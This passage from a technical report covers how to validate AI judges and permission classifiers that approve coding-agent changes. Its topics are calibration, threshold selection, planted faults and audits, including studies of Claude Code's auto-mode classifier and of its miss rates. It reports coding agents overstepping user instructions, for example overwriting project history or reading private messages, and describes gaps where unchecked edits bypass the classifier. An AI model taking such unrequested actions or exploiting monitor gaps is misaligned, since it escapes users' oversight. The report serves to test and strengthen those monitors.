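If the company automatically merges changes that score at least 0.9, every automatic approval comes from the row with the 10-point error. The average error is only 2.5 points because it includes the other 800 changes, which engineers will review anyway. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) criticise ECE for the same reason in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* and propose a score based only on very high and very low confidence. A simpler remedy is to report the gap above the approval threshold separately, with its confidence interval.

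ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the predictions, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out. Small groups inflate ECE because their approval rates vary by chance. If reviewers approve 80% of a certain kind of change, the observed rate in a group of 20 will miss 80% by about 7 points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated predictor would appear to have an error.

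The Brier score avoids grouping. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the reviewer approved and 0 if not. Lower is better. If all 200 changes in the top row had a prediction of exactly 0.95, their score would be

(170 × 0.05² + 30 × 0.95²) / 200 = 0.1375.

Predicting 0.85 would have given a Brier score of 0.1275, so 10 points of overconfidence added only 0.01. The Brier score is more useful for detecting predictors that can't distinguish changes reviewers approve from those they reject. A predictor that predicted 0.71, the overall approval rate, for all 1,000 changes would have an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.206, compared with about 0.169 for the predictor in the table.

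### Sources of confidence

A trained classifier produces a probability directly, but engineers who use a language-model judge have to choose how to get one. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to the words "accept" and "refuse" (token probability), or prompt it for a numerical confidence score. They can also prompt it for a verdict ten times and count how often the most common one appears (repeated sampling).

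*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced a fourth method, simulated annotators. The judge evaluates the same case several times, usually five, and each time the prompt includes a few examples of how a different person judged earlier cases. The confidence score is the average probability of the winning verdict across these runs, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree.

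The table compares these methods using results from Jung and colleagues and from *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026). AUROC is the chance that a correct verdict has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A verdict is correct if the judge chose the answer people preferred.

| Source of confidence | GPT-4 Turbo on summaries: ECE | AUROC | Qwen2.5 14B on MT-Bench: ECE | AUROC |
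|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 19.6 points | 0.731 | 23.4 points | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 19.4 | 0.548 | 11.4 | 0.450 |
| Simulated annotators | 3.9 | 0.755 | 18.2 | 0.600 |
| Token probability, averaged over both orders | not tested | not tested | 17.4 | 0.777 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error for Qwen, but was slightly worse than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. A judge that always gave a number near its average accuracy would produce a similar result. Badshah and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.50 for stated confidence across four judges and three benchmarks, so a threshold on such scores would send cases to people almost at random.

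Simulated annotators did very well with GPT-4 Turbo and less well with Qwen. The Qwen version counted five votes instead of averaging probabilities, which gives a coarser score and may explain part of the difference. Most of the method's benefit probably comes from varying the prompt rather than from imitating real people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the human verdicts in the examples with random ones, GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error on summaries still fell from 19.6 to 7.9 points, about three-quarters of the improvement seen with the real verdicts.

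Averaging over both orders keeps position bias out of the confidence score, but it works only when the judge compares two answers, so a company whose predictor judges one change at a time can't use it.

Repeated sampling measures consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake ten times looks certain. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 35 points with repeated sampling and 26 with stated confidence. For DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, repeated sampling had the smaller error (7 points against 12), perhaps because the model's reasoning varied more between attempts.

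Engineers with access to a judge model's internals can also use its activations to predict whether its verdict is right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) does this with a linear model.

### How overconfident judges are

Tian and colleagues measured the stated confidence of 14 judges on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Calibration errors ranged from 12 points for Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-R1 to 74 for Mistral Nemo, with GPT-4o at 39. The errors were mostly due to overconfidence. When Llama 3.3 70B gave a confidence within 10 points of either end of the scale, it was right only 54% of the time.

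The larger errors are probably exaggerated. Mistral Nemo was right on 20% of pairs, although guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.3 70B was right on 42%, but in the 21-judge study it matched at least 65% of the labels on the same benchmark. The scoring may have counted a verdict as wrong if it changed when the answers swapped places, which would lower accuracy without lowering the judge's confidence in each verdict.

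Predictions of human preference are also overconfident. *Trust or Escalate* includes reliability plots for GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers. When the model's token probabilities were in the highest range, people agreed with it in only about 76% of cases. When simulated annotators were used to estimate confidence instead, agreement in the highest range was 89%.

The problem persists in newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest.

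Neither of those studies tested judges. If the pattern holds for code review, though, a sample full of easy changes could hide overconfidence on the difficult ones. The company should make separate reliability tables for routine and difficult changes.

### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each score with one that better matches reviewers' past verdicts. The simplest common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every prediction by a number T:

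new log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T.

With T = 1.7, a prediction of 0.95 becomes 0.85, which corrects the top row of the reliability table. But 0.85 also becomes 0.74 and 0.70 becomes 0.62, although reviewers approved 85% and 71% of those changes. Because the same T applies to every prediction, it can't correct an error in only part of the range without making other predictions less accurate.

The company could instead replace every score in a row with the share of that row's changes that reviewers approved, and check the result on a new sample. The top two rows would then both score 0.85. Those scores would be accurate, but they would show that the predictor doesn't pick out any group of changes that reviewers approve 95% of the time. Recalibration corrects the probabilities but doesn't make the predictor better at telling which changes are bad.

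Recalibration can also fail on a new kind of task. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted corrections to the stated confidence of eight small judges on one task and tested them on another. They used eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and code, which gave 448 combinations of judge, fitting task and test task. The labels recorded whether each answer was correct.

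| Correction | Average ECE | Share of cases with a worse Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 points | – |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another task | 28 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | 37 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | 25 | 9% |

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can fit one task more closely but give misleading confidence scores on the next. Sixteen labels from the new task worked better than 24 from an old one. The remaining 25-point error is partly noise, because each test had only 24 answers in four groups of six. With groups that small, even a perfectly calibrated judge could show an error of up to about 16 points.

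Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new work without labels or further assumptions. Suppose the predictor gives all of a new agent's changes the same score, and reviewers would approve either 25% or 75% of them. The unlabelled changes look the same in both cases, so any probability the company chooses will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

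After recalibrating, the company has to choose its threshold again. When the researchers applied Platt scaling but still accepted every answer scoring at least 0.5, the share accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the expected cost of the decisions rose by more than 40%.

### Choosing a threshold with *Trust or Escalate*

Jung and colleagues developed a way to choose a threshold without trusting the scores as probabilities. They call it selective evaluation, because the judge decides only the cases above the threshold. It works as follows:

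1. Collect human verdicts on a sample that played no part in building the judge. The main experiments used 500.
2. Set a target, such as 90% agreement, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.
3. Start with a very high threshold. Count how often people disagree with the judge above it, and compute an upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate.
4. If the limit is no higher than the target allows, here 10%, lower the threshold and test again. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.
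5. Accept new verdicts at or above that threshold and escalate the rest.

Testing many thresholds usually requires a stricter standard for each test, but that isn't necessary here because the order is fixed. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one passes its test, which happens at most 10% of the time. The first threshold can't be too high, because a 10% limit on disagreement requires at least 22 cases, even if people agree with the judge on all of them.

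*Trust or Escalate* used three judges in order of strength, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, each with its own confidence threshold. When one judge was uncertain, the case went to the next. If GPT-4 Turbo was also uncertain, the system abstained, which in the code pipeline would mean sending the change to an engineer. The results below are averages over 1,000 random splits of the data. Coverage is the share of cases that the judges decided.

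| Target agreement | Summaries: agreement | Coverage | Chatbot answers: agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| 85% | 86.1% | 67.6% | 86.2% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 48.1% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% | – | – |

GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot comparisons when it had to decide all of them, so the higher figures come largely from leaving out doubtful cases. If coverage were the same for code review as for summaries, a 95% target would send 711 of the pipeline's 1,000 daily changes to engineers. They would spend 237 hours a day on review, compared with 333 without a predictor.

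The method met the 90% target for summaries in 90.8% of the splits, as intended. Accepting GPT-4 Turbo's verdict whenever the model gave it a probability of at least 0.9 met the target in only 42%. Choosing the lowest threshold with enough agreement in the sample, without allowing for chance, met it in 47.5%.

Simulated annotators account for much of the method's cost. At the 85% target for chatbot answers, using five simulations per case cost 2.8 times as much as having GPT-4 Turbo judge every case once. Using one simulation cost about a third less than GPT-4 Turbo and lowered coverage only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

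People also disagreed more about the cases that the judges left undecided. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer for those cases, compared with 90.2% for the rest. It makes sense to escalate these cases, but the decision on an escalated change may depend on which engineer receives it. The company could assign two engineers to such changes, or clarify the criteria if the same kind of dispute recurs.

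### Retests and variations

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) retested the method with other judges at a target of 85%. The method should have met the target in at least 90% of runs, but with simulated annotators it did so in 37% to 91%, depending on the dataset and judges. When they trained a small neural network to produce the confidence scores instead, the method met the target in 43% to 95% of runs, still short of 90% in six of eight settings.

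The paper attributes the failures to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation. The fixed order of tests limits unsafe choices to 10% even if the scores rank cases badly, so poor ranking should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. Yet on one dataset, the version with token probabilities missed the target in all 1,000 runs. Something else in the set-up probably broke the method's assumptions, perhaps the way it combined thresholds for three judges. A company should therefore test its chosen threshold on a second sample before relying on it.

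*SCOPE* gives a weaker guarantee, that the error rate will meet the target on average over many calibration samples. With a 10% limit, the average error rate was 9.7% to 9.9%, but individual samples could easily have led to error rates above 10%. A company usually calibrates with one sample, so the guarantee from *Trust or Escalate* suits it better.

The judge can also look for more evidence before sending a case to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), judges checked factual answers, searched the web when they were uncertain, and abstained only if they were still uncertain after the search. Similarly, a code predictor could run extra tests or read the payment company's documentation before asking an engineer.

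### A worked threshold

Suppose the company decides in advance to merge any change that scores at least 0.9. In a fresh sample, 300 changes score that high, and reviewers refuse 12 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 4%, but the true rate could be higher. The upper 95% limit is the rate R at which 12 or fewer disagreements would occur only 5% of the time:

P(12 or fewer disagreements in 300, if the true rate is R) = 0.05.

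The solution is about 6.4%, so the company can promise 93% agreement, which allows 7% disagreement, but not 95%. With 300 changes, it could promise 95% only if there were no more than 8 disagreements. If the observed disagreement rate stayed at 4%, it would need about 1,400 changes to make that promise.

The calculation is valid only because the company fixed the threshold first. If it had tried 20 thresholds and kept the one with the best result, a simple correction would divide the 5% error allowance by 20. The limit would rise to about 8.3%, so the company could promise only 91%. Badshah and colleagues use the same correction in the conservative version of their method, which searches over many pairs of thresholds.

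Even 93% agreement may be a poor result, because if only 5% of the pipeline's changes are bad, merging everything would give 95%. The threshold is useful only if the target is well above the share of good changes. To promise 99% agreement at the same confidence level, the company would need at least 299 changes above the threshold with no disagreements.

The company can decide how strict to be by comparing the time a review takes with the harm a bad change would do. If a review takes 20 minutes and a bad change takes 600 minutes to repair, a review that always finds the fault is worthwhile when the chance of a bad change exceeds 20/600, or 3.3%. If reviewers catch only 80% of faults, the threshold rises to 4.2%. A leaked password does far more harm than 600 minutes of lost work, so changes that touch passwords need a lower threshold. Drexler's suggestion to ask people about uncertain actions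 that would concern them follows similar logic.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the sample and the future cases to be independent draws from the same source, judged by the same kind of reviewers. Jung and colleagues tested a change of source by choosing thresholds on some chatbots' answers and applying them to other chatbots' answers. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, but coverage at the 90% target fell from 48.1% to 31.8%. All the answers came from one dataset, so work from a new coding agent, or from one that has learned to raise its scores, could differ more from the sample than these answers did.

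Related changes also weaken the guarantee. If the 300 changes came from 30 tasks and had the correlation assumed earlier, they would carry about as much information as 107 independent ones, so the limit of 6.4% would be too low.

The promised agreement rate is also an average over all changes above the threshold. If overall agreement is 93%, it could be 96% on ordinary changes and 66% on the 10% of changes that alter a database. The company can set a separate threshold for database changes, but it then needs a large enough sample of them.

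Finally, the guarantee covers only agreement with the reviewers who supplied the verdicts, so it does not protect against mistakes that the predictor shares with them. The same calculation can limit actual errors if the labels record whether each change was sound, but collecting such labels takes more investigation than an ordinary review.

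## Planting known faults to compare the predictor with reviewers

A company can find out whether its predictor or its engineers miss more bad changes by giving both of them changes it knows are bad, called planted faults. For example, an engineer takes a sound change to the checkout code, removes the safeguard against double payment, and submits the result as if a coding agent had written it. If the predictor or a reviewer approves the change, that counts as a mistake. Reviewers' mistakes can't be counted when their verdicts are used as the standard.

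The predictor and a randomly assigned engineer judge each planted change separately, under normal working conditions. The pipeline then discards the change before it reaches the codebase. Engineers may know that the company plants faults, but not which changes contain them.

Suppose the company plants 200 faults. The predictor and the engineers both catch 90, only the predictor catches 50, only the engineers catch 20, and neither catches the other 40. The predictor misses 60 of the 200, or 30%, and the engineers miss 90, or 45%. If the two were equally good, a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur less than once in 1,000 trials.

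Reviewing 200 planted faults at twenty minutes each takes 67 hours. If 5% of changes contain a natural fault, engineers would have to review about 4,000 changes to find 200 natural faults.

### Making the faults realistic and varied

The quickest way to make faults is to use a mutation tool, which alters one small piece of working code, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found that the standard alterations in two popular tools cover only 10 of 23 common kinds of bug. The resulting bugs were also too easy, since leading models repaired at least 90% of them in a pilot. The researchers instead gave a language model the task description and a list of defect types, and asked it for mistakes a programmer might plausibly make on that task.

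Experienced programmers trying to tell these bugs from supposedly natural ones were right 55% of the time, close to chance. But the "natural" bugs came from a collection that the paper elsewhere calls synthetic, so the result may show only that two sets of artificial bugs look alike.

People can also write the faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors at OpenAI added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They were asked to check that a language-model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. Other contractors then reviewed the code, spending a median of about fifty minutes on each example, but the models still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did.

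Choosing faults that a model misses makes a test harder, but it also biases the comparison against that model. If a company keeps only the faults its predictor missed, it will overstate the predictor's miss rate. It should use a different model to filter out easy faults, or skip the filtering.

For years, airports have planted faults by projecting images of guns and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' baggage. Screeners who miss too many have to retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from an airport where screeners caught 88% of projected threats on average. After adjusting for how they chose the images, the researchers estimated that 34% looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats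 projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners may catch some projected threats because the images look wrong, so the 88% average could overstate the share of real weapons they would find.

In the code pipeline, an unusual commit time or a change of coding style could reveal that a fault was planted. The fault should also pass the automatic tests, since the pipeline would otherwise stop it before anyone reviewed it. Faults that cause no visible failure are much harder for people to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent whose output was sometimes faulty. They readily identified faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling confident in their checks.

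### Making sure the verdict is really known

A planted change is useful only if it is actually a fault. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of hardware code, which describes the circuits on a chip. The benchmark began with 120 pairs of correct and faulty designs, each pair written to the same specification. Inspection showed that six of the "faulty" designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the faults the models seemed to miss, so Mahmud removed them.

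Whoever judges a change must have access to the information that makes it bad. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that decide whether a coding agent's actions stay within the user's request. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. Of 143 actions that the key classed as out of scope, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's earlier commands.

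When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the miss rate of the checker in Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 67% to 8% on the same 24 actions. Its false rejection rate fell from 42% to 2%. Most of the apparent misses therefore occurred because the checker lacked the rules it needed to judge the actions correctly. Such misses could still harm a user, but the remedy is to state the rules. A company that blamed the checker's judgment instead might waste money on a stronger model.

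### Including good changes

A predictor that refuses everything catches every planted fault, so the test also needs good changes. The best ones are close copies of the faulty changes with the fault removed, because the predictor then can't succeed by refusing a whole category of changes, such as anything that touches payments.

Mahmud's matched pairs show why a test should include correct designs as well as faulty ones. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of faulty designs, so a test with only faulty designs would have found little difference between them. On correct designs, their false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1 had the highest rate, though it missed only 1.8% of the faults. Models also sometimes rejected faulty designs for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty designs faulty but identified the actual defect in only 41%. A company can ask for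 a reason with each refusal and count a fault as caught only if the reason names it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured the same trade-off in models that check other models' work. Giving the checkers a detailed record of how the work was done cut their miss rate from 1.4% to 0%, but raised false rejections from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of good and bad items, the detailed record is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false rejection. In the code pipeline, where 5% of items are bad, the record prevents 0.7 misses per 1,000 items and causes about 200 extra false rejections, so a miss would have to be about 285 times as bad.

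### Anthropic's test of auto mode

The largest published comparison of this kind covers single actions by a coding agent. Claude Code normally asks the user for permission before it runs a command that could do damage. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model decides instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. Edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files go ahead without a check.

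Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. They also ran the classifier on the same commands.

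The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier approved** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
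| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier gave the same verdict on 137 + 110 = 247 commands, or 23.5%. Cohen's kappa is about 0.02, so they agreed hardly more often than chance. The classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, even though it failed badly by the usual standards of validation.

Higher agreement with the testers would have meant worse protection. A classifier that approved every command would have caught nothing yet agreed with the testers on 910 of the 1,053 commands (86%), while a perfect classifier would have agreed with them on only 13.6%. Training a predictor to match these testers' verdicts would have taught it to approve dangerous commands.

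Ordinary traffic would have hidden the problem. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and in an earlier test the classifier allowed 99.6% of ordinary actions. If both rates held on the same safe prompts, users and the classifier would agree on at least 96.6% of them. Adding one dangerous command per 1,000 prompts would lower overall agreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

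The table also indicates that sending everything the classifier approved to one of these testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

### Limits of the study

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to support making auto mode the default. The task was also artificial, because the testers had no codebase of their own to protect and nearly all the prompts they answered were harmless. The dangerous commands were plainly dangerous, so most testers could probably have recognised them by reading carefully. The study therefore measures how often people stop reading, and it doesn't show that the classifier has better judgment than an attentive engineer.

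Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few dozen, the classifier's 89% would be much less certain than if each of the 1,053 verdicts had been on a different command. The study also swapped in only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often the classifier or the testers rejected safe ones.

People did much better in a smaller study. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who decided on each action themselves approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. Almost a third of those approvals were for phoning the airport to confirm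 a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that action, the rate was 32%. Sessions took only about 11 minutes, so these people had less time to lose concentration. They also had more reason to pay attention, because more than a third of the actions were overreaching.

Yan also tested a model that could either allow an action or escalate it to the user. It escalated all seven overreaching actions and three of the 11 necessary ones. But users then approved 46% of the overreaching actions it had escalated, so a predictor that identifies every bad action can still give little protection if users approve what it escalates.

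Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks switched off, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier, because the agents resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts make people approve without reading, but wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results.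 He also notes that the classifier still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had published less favourable figures. The classifier's false rejection rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

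Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. In August it still advised people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Why reviewers stop noticing

The testers seemed to pay less attention as they worked. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

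Users seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to decide. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging or mishandling files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do.

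People are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets in a visual search when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute such misses mainly to drifting attention. Reading code differs from searching a picture, but a reviewer who has approved 200 sound changes in a row may well read the next one less closely.

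A test in which half the changes are bad would therefore make engineers look better than they are in daily work. Planting five faults a day among the pipeline's 1,000 changes would raise the share of bad changes only from 5% to about 5.5%. At that rate, planting 200 faults would take 40 days.

Even a few planted faults can change how people review. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the real ones without raising more false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and mostly applied to targets resembling the planted ones. If a company plants only payment faults, its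 engineers may get better at catching those but not leaked passwords.

Planting therefore helps keep reviewers alert, but the measured miss rate may be lower than the rate before planting began. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking reviewers' catch rate on planted faults over time, which would reveal a decline like the one in Anthropic's study.

### Why planted and natural faults give different miss rates

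Real faults can be harder to catch than planted ones in the same code. For 42 of his hardware designs, Mahmud had both a real fault made by a language model and a planted one made by altering a single operation. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). He suggests that this is because a planted fault is one visibly wrong symbol in otherwise good code, while a real one is surrounded by plausible code written by a model.

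Planted faults can also differ in kind from real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compared faults injected into data pipelines with 10 real incidents. Almost all the real incidents were logic errors with no visible symptom, but the injected faults included structural ones, some of which caused obvious failures.

Miss rates for auto mode vary widely with the bad actions used to test it. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found the highest rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using tasks they deliberately made ambiguous. Yang and colleagues later reused these tasks with a newer version of Claude Code.

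| Bad actions | Tested by | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks, after improvements to the classifier | Apollo Research, for Anthropic | 7% |
| Plainly dangerous commands | Anthropic | 11% |
| Real overreaching actions | Anthropic | 17% |
| Actions on ambiguous tasks | Yang and colleagues | 54% |
| Actions on ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

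The classifier changed between some of these tests, but the choice of actions probably explains most of the range. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload was different. They also counted edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. These edits made up 37% of the actions that changed something. On the actions that did go through the classifier, its miss rate was 70%. A company should likewise send planted faults through its whole pipeline, since testing the predictor alone wouldn't reveal any route around it.

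Collections of natural faults are also biased, because they contain only faults that someone noticed. Anthropic's 52 real actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. McAleese and colleagues found that bugs people had already caught in ordinary work were easier for other people to spot than planted bugs.

The mix of faults can even determine whether the predictor or the engineers miss fewer. Suppose the predictor misses 5% of obvious faults and 50% of subtle ones, while engineers miss 30% and 40%. If half the planted faults are obvious, the predictor misses 27.5% overall and the engineers 35%. If only a tenth of natural faults are obvious, the predictor misses 45.5% and the engineers 39%. The company should therefore report miss rates separately for each kind of fault, and recalculate the overall rates as it learns how often its agents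 produce each kind.

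## Auditing accepted outputs

Planted faults show how well a predictor catches the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant. To find out how many bad changes get through in practice, a company has to check some of the changes the predictor accepted. In an audit, engineers manually review a random sample of changes the predictor has already decided on.

### The rule of three

Suppose engineers check 300 accepted changes and find nothing wrong. The true share of bad changes, p, could still be above zero. If the changes are independent, the chance of finding no faults in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is compatible with a clean audit at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

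(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean audit of 300 changes puts the rate of bad changes below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, engineers would have to check about 3,000 changes and find no bad ones. At twenty minutes per change, the first audit takes 100 hours and the second takes 1,000.

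The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if the engineers find one fault, 6.3 if they find two, and 7.8 if they find three. One fault in 300 checks therefore raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

A limit of 1% may still be too high. On the invented day at the start of this report, the predictor accepted 941 changes, so a 1% rate would let through about nine bad ones.

### A worked audit

Over ten days, the predictor accepts 9,500 changes and rejects 500. Engineers check random samples of 300 accepted changes and 100 rejected ones, which takes 133 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 3,333 hours.

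| | Decided | Checked | Found bad | Estimated bad in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 9,500 | 300 | 3 | 95 |
| **Rejected** | 500 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 400 | 43 | 295 |

Three faults in 300 is 1%, which implies about 95 bad changes among the 9,500 accepted. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20 to 275. Forty in 100 implies that the predictor caught about 200 bad changes, so its catch rate is

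200 / (200 + 95) = 68%,

and its miss rate is 32%. The other 300 rejections were false, about 3% of all good changes.

The catch rate is much less certain than it looks. It is 91% if the predictor missed 20 bad changes, but 42% if it missed 275.

The company could not have calculated the catch rate from the accepted changes alone, because the rate also depends on how many of the rejected changes were bad. With 95 misses, the predictor would have caught 84% of bad changes if all 500 rejected changes had been bad, but only 34% if 50 had been. The company also needed the rejected sample to find false rejections.

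### Verification bias

Pooling the checked changes gives a catch rate that is much too high. Engineers found 43 bad changes, and the predictor had rejected 40 of them, or 93%. But engineers checked one in five rejected changes and only one in 32 accepted ones, so the sample contains too few of the bad changes that the predictor accepted.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than those who test negative. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a cancer scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50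 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers caught and 50 missed, so the scan caught 57% of all the cancers.

*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. A code pipeline produces it by default, because engineers seldom look at the changes the predictor accepts.

Scaling up removes the bias, but the resulting estimate depends on very few cases. In the worked audit, finding two faults among the accepted changes instead of three would have raised the catch rate from 68% to 76%, and finding none would have raised it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected catch rate of 100%. They calculate that one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

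The company should also judge accepted and rejected changes by the same standard, rather than having engineers review the rejected ones and waiting for incident reports on the accepted ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is, for both healthy and sick patients.

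### Sampling some changes more heavily

A simple random sample gives every accepted change the same chance of being checked. This makes the estimate easy to calculate, but the engineers spend most of their checking time on changes that are almost certainly fine. The company could instead check more of the changes that the predictor barely accepted, or those that could do the most harm.

The estimate stays unbiased if each bad change counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

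estimated number of bad changes = sum of 1/π over the bad changes found,

where π is the chance that the audit would select that change. Every accepted change must have some chance of selection, because no weighting can make up for a group that the engineers never check.

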